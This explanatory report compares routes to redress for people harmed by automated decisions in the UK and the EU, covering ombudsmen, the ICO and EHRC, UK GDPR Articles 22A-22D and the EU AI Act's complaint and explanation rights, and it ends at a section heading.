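# Gaps in legal redress when no sector regulator covers an automated decision

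## What a sector regulator provides and what is missing without one

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, wholly or largely, with or without a human sign-off. Lenders use these decisions to grant or refuse credit, employers to choose whom they interview, landlords to screen tenants, online platforms to suspend accounts, and public agencies to pick out claims for fraud checks. Redress is whatever puts things right for a person harmed by a wrong decision, such as a reversal, an explanation, an apology or money. Whether anyone has to provide it depends heavily on the industry.

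Some industries, such as finance, energy and medicines, have a sector regulator, a public body that supervises only that industry. An economy-wide regulator enforces one kind of law in every industry. Officials gave an example of each in evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). William Malcolm described the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, as a whole-economy regulator, and Andrew Breeze described Ofcom, which covers communications, as a sectoral one.

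An automated decision often involves two organisations. The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer, and so is an employer that buys software to sift CVs.

### Two refusals in one week

Suppose a UK bank refuses a woman a loan because of a model's score, and a UK employer rejects a man's job application because screening software ranked it too low. Neither the bank nor the employer gives a reason.

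The loan applicant's bank answers to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which writes the rules on how lenders treat their customers. She complains first to the bank, which has up to eight weeks to give a final response, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Complaints we can help with*. If the response does not satisfy her, she can take her complaint to that service for free. An ombudsman is an independent body that investigates individual complaints and recommends or orders a remedy. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable, and its final decision binds the bank if she accepts it.

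Two Financial Ombudsman Service decisions illustrate the redress available. Bank of Scotland's automated score card turned down a Mr R for a credit card, and the bank told him that it did not know how the system had reached its result. A manual review then approved him. In *DRN-5242765*, from early 2025, the ombudsman ordered the bank to pay him £100 on top of the £40 it had already offered, because its application material had promised a reason. A year later the same bank told a Mr M that he was ineligible for a loan, and would not give the exact reason even to the ombudsman. In *DRN-6102878*, the ombudsman upheld his complaint and awarded £100 because, without a reason, he could not confirm that the bank had acted fairly.

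These sums are small, and the route does not guarantee a loan or even an explanation. When Mr H complained that an automated decision had refused him a loan of about £13,000 for solar panels, the ombudsman found for the lender. He held in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276717* that a lender may set its own criteria and that disclosing them could harm it commercially. The applicant does get an outsider who looks at the file, can demand an answer from the bank, and can make it pay.

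The job applicant does have rights. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which the employer's system scores an application and, if the score falls below a threshold, may reject the applicant before a recruiter has looked at the application. An applicant rejected this way has the right to know about it, contest the result and ask for a human review. But these rights apply only to solely automated decisions, which the ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment findings defines as those with no meaningful human involvement and a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

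No regulator supervises how employers choose among applicants the way the FCA supervises lenders. The man can complain to the employer, and then to the ICO for free. The ICO can press the employer to explain itself or correct its records. It cannot award compensation or make an organisation apologise, and according to its *Outcomes of complaints* it is unlikely to take formal action over any single complaint. To get compensation, he would have to persuade the employer to pay or sue. An employment tribunal can compensate him if the screening discriminated unlawfully, but he has to bring the case and support it with evidence. Many bad rejections are not discriminatory. For example, software may misread CVs, or score a personality trait with no bearing on the work, without treating any group worse than another.

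A redress gap exists when no body will both hear, free of charge, the affected person's complaint about a decision and order a remedy.

### Four questions

The comparison yields four questions that apply to any automated decision in any country.

1. Who supervises the decision-maker?
2. Who hears a complaint free of charge?
3. Who can order a remedy?
4. Who learns that the system is at fault?

These questions need to be kept separate because a country can have a good answer to one and none to another. When the chair of the parliamentary committee asked about matters that fall between regulators, Breeze replied that he couldn't immediately think of anything that no regulator covered, though he mentioned edge cases such as AI chatbots. That is a fair answer about supervision, since data protection and equality law both apply to the employer in our example, but the job applicant's difficulty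 begins with the third question.

Even finance does poorly on the fourth. The ombudsman publishes its decisions, so anyone who reads them can notice that one bank twice failed to explain a refusal. But it rules on one case at a time and does not work by precedent, and a ruling on one loan does not test the model that produced the score. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *202400399* (2024) describes a customer who thought that banks were using "bots" unfit for lending decisions. The customer lost at the ombudsman, then took what they called a systemic problem to the FCA.

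Under the ICO's *Data protection framework*, as it stood in August 2026, twelve complaints about one organisation within a month lead to a short review of what the regulator knows about it. The ICO counts these complaints by organisation rather than by software, so fifty employers using the same faulty screening tool could attract 550 complaints in a month between them without any one of them reaching twelve.

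### Where the job applicant's claim breaks down

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the path a harmed person has to follow into four steps: starting a claim, finding the right avenue, gathering evidence, and receiving a decision and responding to it. The steps overlap in practice, and the job applicant can fail at any of them.

A rejected job applicant has to suspect that something went wrong before he can start a claim. The ICO asked employers about their recruitment tools in 2025, and its *Key findings* report that candidates could generally tell a tool was in use, because they were sitting its tests, but that most privacy notices were too general to explain what the tool did with their information. Rejection is also the normal result, so a faulty rejection looks like any other. One company in the findings receives around 10,000 applications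 for 100 roles and so rejects about 9,900 of them.

A job applicant seeking redress has to choose between the employer, the ICO, a tribunal and the courts, each of which deals with part of the problem, whereas a loan applicant needs to approach only one body. At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The ICO also found that many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and having a person review it. An applicant who asks may well succeed this way, though it depends on the employer's goodwill and competence.

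Evidence is probably his biggest problem. He would want his score, the cut-off and some idea of how other applicants fared, but the employer or the developer holds all of that. Some of it may not exist, because many of the employers had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased outcomes. He can usefully ask the employer for the personal data it holds on him. Mr R, the credit card customer, learned more about his refusal from such a request than from his complaint to the bank. But the applicant would receive only his own data, and discrimination shows up in how a group is treated. And nobody will decide the case against the employer because it cannot explain its decision, which is how Mr M won.

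A complaint to the ICO may not lead to a decision. The ICO sorts complaints by the seriousness of the harm, among other criteria, and records some for information only, without investigating them further. Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, have threatened to sue over this. In Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, one campaigner likened the system to a digital bin, and the ICO replied that with complaints at a record high, it has to put its limited resources where the risk of harm is greatest. Even a finding in the applicant's favour would not bring any payment, and by then the employer has probably filled the post.

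### What software changes

Recruiters were rejecting people without explanation long before anyone automated the work, so it is reasonable to ask why software should need special treatment.

Automation's role in a decision is easy to miss, even for the organisation using it. The ICO contacted 37 employers. Most of those it spoke to thought it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them probably were. These figures do not measure how common the practice is, because the ICO picked employers that it expected to be using such tools, and they took part voluntarily. The mistake seems to arise because employers buy these tools to save time, and they save the most when nobody reads the low-scoring applications. An employer that does not recognise a decision as automated will not offer the safeguards for automated decisions. Public bodies have also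 left people unaware of automated tools by not disclosing them. Pi and Proctor cite Pittsburgh, where a predictive policing algorithm ran from February 2017 and the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper.

A faulty rule in software also affects everyone it applies to, at every employer that uses it, whereas a careless recruiter harms only the applicants in one pile of CVs. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which had tried to identify people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person had not permanently left. Some had come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. In the United States, hiring software used by a company called iTutorGroup rejected more than 200 qualified applicants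 because of their age, though each rejection on its own looked like bad luck. Reversing one such decision leaves the rule in place for the next person, but once someone finds the fault, it can be corrected for everyone at once.

Responsibility is also split. The ICO's earlier audits of developers found that employers sometimes use a tool to make decisions that its developer designed it only to support. Each company can then blame the other. The developer may also refuse to disclose how the system works. Teachers in Houston, whose jobs were at risk from an algorithm's ratings, went to court. They could not check the ratings because the developer, the SAS Institute, treated the algorithm's workings as a trade secret. Pi and Proctor discuss split responsibility as the "many hands" problem, in which several organisations produce an outcome and none answers for it. The loan applicant, by contrast,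 can complain to the bank, which has to answer her regardless of who built the model.

### Five views on closing the gap

In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that existing law already applies, with the same duties whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended a new AI ombudsman, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, has compared AI with medicines, which have their own regulator. The European Commission supported civil liability. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its legal duties had caused the harm, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of consensus, as Pi and Proctor recount.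 Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, looked to consumer law and cited the agency's action against companies behind illegal robocalls as a model for AI cases. Masaar's *Redress and Remedy* argues that complaints can also help detect faulty systems, because regulators who collate them can spot trends in the harm those systems do.

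## Decisions without a sector regulator in the United Kingdom

In the UK, each automated decision falls to whichever bodies already deal with that industry or branch of law, so ministers can argue that existing law covers everything. How much help a person gets varies greatly by type of decision.

The table below gives the answers to the four questions for nine kinds of decision, with credit and insurance as the comparison covered by a sector regulator. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, have powers over every kind of decision listed, so the table names them only where few other bodies have a role. Where the UK's nations have different bodies, the entries are for England.

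| Decision | Who supervises? | Who hears a complaint free of charge? | Who can order a remedy? | Who is placed to spot a faulty system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and insurance (comparison) | FCA | Financial Ombudsman Service | Financial Ombudsman Service; courts | FCA and the ombudsman, from complaints about one firm |
| Recruitment | ICO; EHRC | ICO, on personal data only | Employment tribunal, for discrimination; county court, for data protection breaches | Employer; ICO, if it audits |
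| Management and dismissal of workers | ICO; EHRC; Fair Work Agency, on pay | ICO, on personal data; Fair Work Agency, on underpayment | Employment tribunal; Fair Work Agency, on underpayment | Employer; ICO, if it audits |
| Private tenant selection | Local councils; ICO; EHRC | Letting agents' redress schemes; for landlords, only the ICO on personal data until the new ombudsman opens | Redress scheme, against an agent; county court | Screening company |
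| Education software | Ofsted, for schools; Ofqual, for exams | Department for Education, about schools; Office of the Independent Adjudicator, about universities | Courts; First-tier Tribunal, for disability discrimination in schools | School or university; Ofqual, for exam grades |
| Shop facial recognition | ICO; EHRC | ICO, on personal data only | County court | Shop and its supplier; ICO, if it audits |
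| Platform account bans | Ofcom | The platform itself | Courts | Platform; Ofcom |
| Welfare and tax checks | ICO; EHRC | Independent Case Examiner, for welfare; the Adjudicator, for tax | First-tier Tribunal | The department that runs the check |
| Policing | Police inspectorate; ICO; EHRC | The police force, with the Independent Office for Police Conduct for serious cases | Courts | Police forces; Home Office |
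| Advice from general chatbots | Ofcom, for some chatbots and only for certain harmful content | ICO, on personal data only | Courts | Developer |

Benefit claimants have better legal redress than job applicants. If the Department for Work and Pensions stops a payment, the claimant can ask it to reconsider and then appeal for free to the First-tier Tribunal, which can substitute its own decision. But the tribunal decides whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and it rarely needs to ask why software selected that person. Claimants also cannot appeal merely because a department has chosen to check their claim, which departments do on a large scale. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that the government's public register of algorithms listed more than 100 tools by November 2025, including tools that score the risk of Universal Credit claims and help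 choose whom to investigate for tax.

Employment tribunals charge no fee either. An employee with enough service who is dismissed because of a software rating can claim unfair dismissal, and the employer then has to prove its reason. Job applicants have no such claim and generally have to show discrimination. Even a worker with a good case may need help to bring it. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. He struggled to find out where he could complain other than in court, and he could not have afforded to sue without the EHRC's support.

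Platform users have a sector regulator but no independent complaints body. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms run their own complaints procedures, but Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints. The same problem arises with the age checks the Act has brought in, some of which use software to judge whether a user is an adult. A user whom the software misjudges appeals to the company that chose it. Breeze told the committee that people should know when an automated system has made a decision about them and should have a right of appeal and redress.

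### The Fair Work Agency and the landlord ombudsman

Two recent Acts add bodies that will fill part of this gap. The Employment Rights Act 2025 created the Fair Work Agency to enforce the minimum wage, holiday pay and statutory sick pay, along with the rules for employment agencies and gangmasters. If scheduling software undercounts a warehouse worker's hours and pushes their pay below the legal minimum, the worker can report the employer for free, and the agency can order the employer to pay the arrears. The agency does not decide whether an employer should have hired or dismissed someone, so it cannot help a rejected job applicant unless an employment agency broke the rules the Fair Work Agency enforces.

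The Renters' Rights Act 2025 provides for an ombudsman that private landlords in England will have to join. The government said in late 2025 that it expected to make membership compulsory in 2028. Letting agents already have to belong to a redress scheme, so until then a tenant's access to a free complaints body depends on whether the landlord uses an agent. The ombudsman should be able to hear from prospective tenants as well as current ones. It is less clear how it would help an applicant ranked last by screening software, because a landlord with ten applicants for one flat has to refuse nine and may lawfully choose on many grounds.

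### What the economy-wide regulators can and cannot order

For most of the other decisions, the person affected has to rely on the ICO or the EHRC. The ICO, which by November 2026 called itself the Information Commission's Office, can audit organisations and order them to change or stop what they do with personal data. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) lists criminal prosecution among the regulator's other options. Breaches of the rules on solely automated decisions fall in the higher band of fines, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

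The ICO's investigative powers have also grown. Malcolm told MPs and peers on 4 February 2026 that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would let the ICO compel witnesses and require a company to pay for a technical report by a third party. He expected such reports to let the ICO "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models, which could give it evidence that an individual complainant can almost never get. ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026) confirms that every remaining part of the Act had taken effect by 19 June.

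The EHRC can investigate an organisation it suspects of discrimination, demand evidence, issue a notice against unlawful conduct and ask a court to stop it. It can also support a person's case, as it did for the Uber Eats driver. Its powers are stronger under the Equality Act, which binds employers and service providers, than under the Human Rights Act, which binds only public bodies.

The EHRC, like the ICO, cannot award compensation. Stephenson and Malcolm confirmed to Baroness Chakrabarti that neither regulator can approve or refuse a system before an organisation starts using it. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm said it had no veto as such. A faulty screening tool can therefore reach the market without either regulator seeing it.

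The witnesses differed more over their resources than over their legal powers. Malcolm thought that the ICO had the legal powers it needed, while Stephenson said that the EHRC's problem was capacity. The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut, though she expected a small cost-of-living increase for the following financial year. The EHRC had also taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to discuss future capacity with regulators before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC. By comparison, Ofcom employs about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, according to Breeze.

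The EHRC's budget matters to individuals because some cases reach court only with its support. The budget also affects which systems anyone examines. Stephenson named social security and criminal justice as areas with less regulation, where the EHRC would do more if it had the money.

Malcolm also described a problem that more funding will not solve. When AI agents carry out tasks on someone's behalf, he said, it is often hard to tell where in the supply chain a decision is made, or even whether it is made in the UK. Without knowing who made the decision, a person cannot tell whom to complain about.

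### From prohibition to permission

The rejected job applicant's main rights against the employer come from Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with these articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively, so an applicant rejected by software in January 2026 still relies on the old rule.

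Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the old article, which gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The exceptions were decisions that were necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that wanted software alone to reject candidates had to meet one of these exceptions. Consent was a poor fit because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse.

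The new articles let organisations make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as they provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's own description of the change, from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 22B keeps two restrictions:

- An organisation cannot leave a significant decision to software that uses special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets a stricter test. That test requires a substantial public interest, and the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law.
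- An organisation cannot leave a significant decision to software if it justifies using the data as a "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

Both restrictions can apply to facial recognition in shops. A system that checks shoppers' faces against a watchlist uses biometric data, which is special category data. Preventing crime is one of the recognised legitimate interests, so a shop that relies on that ground could not let the software alone ban someone, assuming a ban counts as a significant decision. But if a guard weighs the match before deciding, neither restriction applies. The shopper could still sue, or complain to the ICO that the match was wrong or the watchlist entry unfair.

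Under Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), interprets the information requirement generously. A general privacy notice is not enough, and the organisation has to explain the particular decision. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation has one month to act on a challenge and can take two more if the request is complex.

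This is more than Mr R or Mr M got from Bank of Scotland. But the human who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision, and nothing in Article 22C gives an outsider the power to reverse it. If the employer reviews the rejection and stands by it, the applicant still has only the ICO and the courts to turn to.

Someone whom software has already rejected has probably lost less protection under the Act than campaigners suggest. Silkie Carlo, who directs the privacy group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reported. But the new article keeps the human review that the old one gave people when an organisation relied on consent or a contract, and it extends the safeguards to decisions made on other grounds. In most cases, though, the applicant can no longer argue that the employer should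 never have left the decision to software.

Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 set parallel but looser rules for the police. They cover only decisions with an adverse effect. A force can also withhold the safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if someone at the force reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The suspect may then never learn that software was involved.

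Stephenson cited a November 2025 Home Office report that found false positive rates of up to 9.9% for black women in the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database. She added that unfairness also comes from where police use the technology, because police in London have used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Forces first used it in 2016, and the government was only starting to consider specific regulation a decade later.

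### How human involvement takes a decision outside the rules

Any decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Articles 22B and 22C, however much the software influenced it. The scope of those articles therefore depends largely on how strictly the ICO and the courts interpret "meaningful human involvement" in Article 22A.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person reviewing an automated decision should do so before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and take account of the relevant data. This should happen for every person affected, so spot checks are insufficient. Designing the system does not count as taking part in its decisions.

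Two of the ICO's examples come from the workplace. In one, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift without human review, so the decision is solely automated. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. Because the manager's review is meaningful human involvement, the employee has no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a second review, even if the clock was wrong. The employee would have to use the employer's grievance procedure or the general right to correct inaccurate data.

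Some outcomes fall outside the rules because the ICO does not regard them as decisions. Employers often start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and software filters out anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. In the ICO's view, the software only enforces a rule that a human set in advance and does not evaluate the candidate. That seems right when the rule is sensible and the form works, but an applicant who ticked the wrong box, or whose foreign qualification the form did not recognise, has no right to a human review under these articles.

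It is hard to say how many decisions still count as solely automated. In a government survey, 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported making solely automated decisions in 2024, rising to 10% of large firms. In finance, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In its impact assessment, the ICO attributes the low figures partly to human involvement in many systems. However, the figures rely on organisations' own descriptions, and the ICO found that employers tended to describe themselves wrongly. The true share is probably higher than 1%, and it would rise further if everyone applied the ICO's strict test.

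Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. A minister could use them to change which decisions are covered, for example by including or excluding those where a recruiter approves the software's ranking in seconds.

Before the Act passed, delli Santi (2025), in *Briefing*, a paper for the Open Rights Group, recommended extending the old article's rights to partly automated decisions. The worker with the faulty clock would then have the same rights as the one whose pay an algorithm sets. Organisations would have to explain and review many more decisions, since so many now involve software. But employers would no longer have an incentive to add a reviewer to avoid the safeguards. Under the present law, an employer that does so has to persuade only itself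 that the review is meaningful.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on what employers told the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers often failed to recognise that their own decisions were solely automated.

The tools scored CVs and written answers, rated candidates on games and psychometric tests, and in some cases assessed the language and tone of a video interview to predict personality. Employers used them mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles, where applicants have little work history. The ICO saw no example of software meant to detect emotions from biometric data.

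Human involvement tended to fall short when candidates were rejected. The ICO expects a person to be meaningfully involved in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. A recruiter who closely reads the top 200 of 10,000 applications has not been meaningfully involved in rejecting the other 9,800. Instead of reading them all, the employer can lawfully accept that the rejections are solely automated and provide the required safeguards.

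Few employers had done so, because most did not think the rules applied to them. Many relied on consent or contract as their legal basis, although the ICO considers these unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. Not all had completed a full data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis the law requires before high-risk processing.

The ICO wrote to the 16 organisations that were probably making solely automated decisions, and they committed to acting on its recommendations. In 2024 it had made almost 300 recommendations to developers of recruitment tools, after audits. This cooperative approach may well improve practice for future applicants more quickly than a few long investigations would, but it does little for past applicants. The ICO looked at employers' processes and not at outcomes, so its report does not describe any candidate who lost a job opportunity. It also did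 not name the 16 organisations or the tools they used, so applicants cannot use the report to find out whether an employer they applied to was among them.

### Draft guidance, a promised code and a new complaints duty

Employers are still waiting for final guidance on exactly what the new articles require. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. ICO's *Technology*, its list of guidance in development, gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date, and on 13 November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

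A statutory code of practice is further off. Regulations requiring the ICO to prepare one came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will feed into the code. So will a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November. It covered six themes, including who counts as the "controller", the organisation legally responsible for the data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) advises companies to start reviewing their systems now, since the ICO expects them to act well before the code takes effect.

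In the meantime, people have gained a simpler right to complain to the organisation itself. Since 19 June 2026, every organisation that handles personal data has had to give people a clear way to make a data protection complaint, acknowledge it within 30 days, investigate it appropriately and tell them the outcome. This duty applies whether or not the decision was solely automated, so the employee with the faulty clock can complain too.

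The new complaints duty has limits as a route to redress. A complaint has to concern personal data, and the organisation judges its own conduct. The organisation has 30 days to acknowledge a complaint, but it must act on a challenge under Article 22C within a month, so a rejected applicant should say explicitly that he is contesting a solely automated decision and wants a human to review it. The duty also adds a step for anyone who hoped to go straight to the regulator. According to Trethowans' *New complaints process required by the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026), the ICO will in most cases send people back to the organisation first, and it sorts the complaints that do reach it by seriousness.

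Many organisations may not be ready for the complaints change. The ICO's research found that among businesses that had heard of the Act, more than two in three did not know whether the change applied to them or wrongly thought it did not. The ICO said it would focus on helping organisations comply rather than on catching them out.

### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

General chatbots fit least well into the areas that sector regulators cover. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that eight in ten UK children and two thirds of adults use them. Some people turn to them for companionship. A chatbot that gives someone bad advice about their tenancy or medication has usually not made a decision about them, as Article 22A defines it, so the safeguards do not apply.

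The Online Safety Act applies to services that let users share content with each other, search services and providers of pornography, so it covers only some chatbots. A chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share what it produces can fall within the Act, but a standalone chatbot that only generates its own replies does not. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledged in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections. When sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok spread on the social network X, Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service in the same way.

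The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to close this gap. A consultation on how to use it opened on 8 December 2026 and runs until 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. The proposals cover chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies within scope would have to assess how likely their service is to produce illegal content and reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine those that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

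These changes concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement to suicide. They would not help someone who followed confident but mistaken advice, because giving such advice is lawful. Breeze told the committee that Parliament had deliberately left out legal but harmful content, except where it harms children. He also said he knew of no other UK body that regulates misinformation.

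Redress for bad financial advice from a chatbot depends heavily on who runs it. If a bank's own chatbot misleads a customer about a product, the bank is responsible, and the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman handles complaints about financial businesses, and the developer of a general chatbot is not normally one. Someone who loses savings by following the same advice from a general chatbot would have to sue the developer, and would probably first have to overcome terms of use that tell users not to rely on the answers.

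## Decisions without a sector regulator in the European Union

Unlike the UK, the European Union has a general law on AI, but a job applicant rejected by software in Lyon is little closer to redress than one in Leeds. This is because the EU's AI Act of 2024 follows the pattern of product safety law. Companies must test, document and monitor risky systems, and public authorities can order a dangerous one off the market, but those authorities do not reopen individual decisions.

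People who want a decision put right depend mostly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and on two newer laws about online platforms and the people who work through them.

### Which uses count as high-risk, and from when

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The employment category includes software that filters job applications or monitors workers' performance.

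The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include private tenant selection, although a screening tool that scores applicants' creditworthiness would probably count. The list also omits a retailer's fraud flag, a platform's ban on an ordinary user and a chatbot's advice. A developer can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as most tools that score job applicants do.

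The Annex III duties should have applied from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates that now apply:

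- **2 February 2025:** bans on certain uses of AI.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act's other rules.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk systems in Annex III.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk systems in regulated products.

Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

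Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the omnibus, the Act will apply to a high-risk system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that buys CV-screening software in 2026 and uses it without significant design changes might never have to meet the high-risk duties. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

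The postponed duty that would help a rejected applicant most at the start requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Until it applies, applicants depend on the GDPR's weaker notice rules to find out that software was involved.

### Complaints under Article 85

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it does not have to rule on the complaint, tell the complainant the result or order the company to do anything for them. The European Parliament proposed a right to challenge the authority's decision in court, but the final text left it out.

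A complaint under the AI Act also has to concern a rule that already applies. A job applicant could now complain about an interview tool that infers emotions, because the Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. But if software misreads an applicant's CV, the applicant can't invoke the Act's rules for high-risk systems until they start to apply in December 2027.

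Finding the right authority takes some effort. Each state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The omnibus itself cites the slow creation of national bodies as a reason for delaying the high-risk rules. States have also made different choices:

- Spain created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA.
- Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency.
- Ireland spread the work across about fifteen existing regulators.
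- Slovenia relies on its communications regulator, whose guide to the new dates is AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The omnibus adds a European body to this list. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone now supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and border control. It also has sole charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But it has authority over deployers only if they are also the developer or belong to the same company. If an employer screens CVs with a tool that a large AI company built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the AI company, and a national authority would supervise the employer. An applicant who cannot tell whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the employer used it would not know which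 authority to approach.

The AI Office can act on an Article 85 complaint before it opens a formal investigation, enter business premises, order a company to explain its system and impose fines. It must publish its decisions and name the companies involved. However, the omnibus gives procedural rights to the company under investigation but none to the person who complained, and any fines go into the EU budget. If a national authority refers a case, the AI Office must tell that authority within four months whether it will act.

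The omnibus may help applicants indirectly through its new version of Article 77. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can ask a market surveillance authority for the documents that companies must keep under the Act, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or deployer if necessary. An equality body that supports an applicant's discrimination claim could then see test results that the applicant could not get alone. Those results may not exist, however, because the omnibus allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check their systems for bias but does not oblige them to check.

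### Explanations under Article 86

Article 86 gives the affected person the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

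The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader than the UK's safeguards in one respect, because it still applies when a human makes the final decision. A recruiter who reads the software's ranking and then rejects a candidate must explain the decision. Article 86 does not entitle the candidate to a review, a reversal or compensation. It also applies only to AI systems as the Act defines them, so a simple clocking-in rule that flags late employees may fall outside it. The Act's list of breaches that attract large fines omits Article 86, so each member state decides the penalties.

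Articles 85 and 86 of the Act have applied since 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to explain. A court may disagree, since the purpose of Article 86 does not depend on the technical standards that caused the delay. Until a court rules on this, an applicant would be wise to ask for an explanation under the GDPR as well.

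### Article 22 and the two rulings that strengthened it

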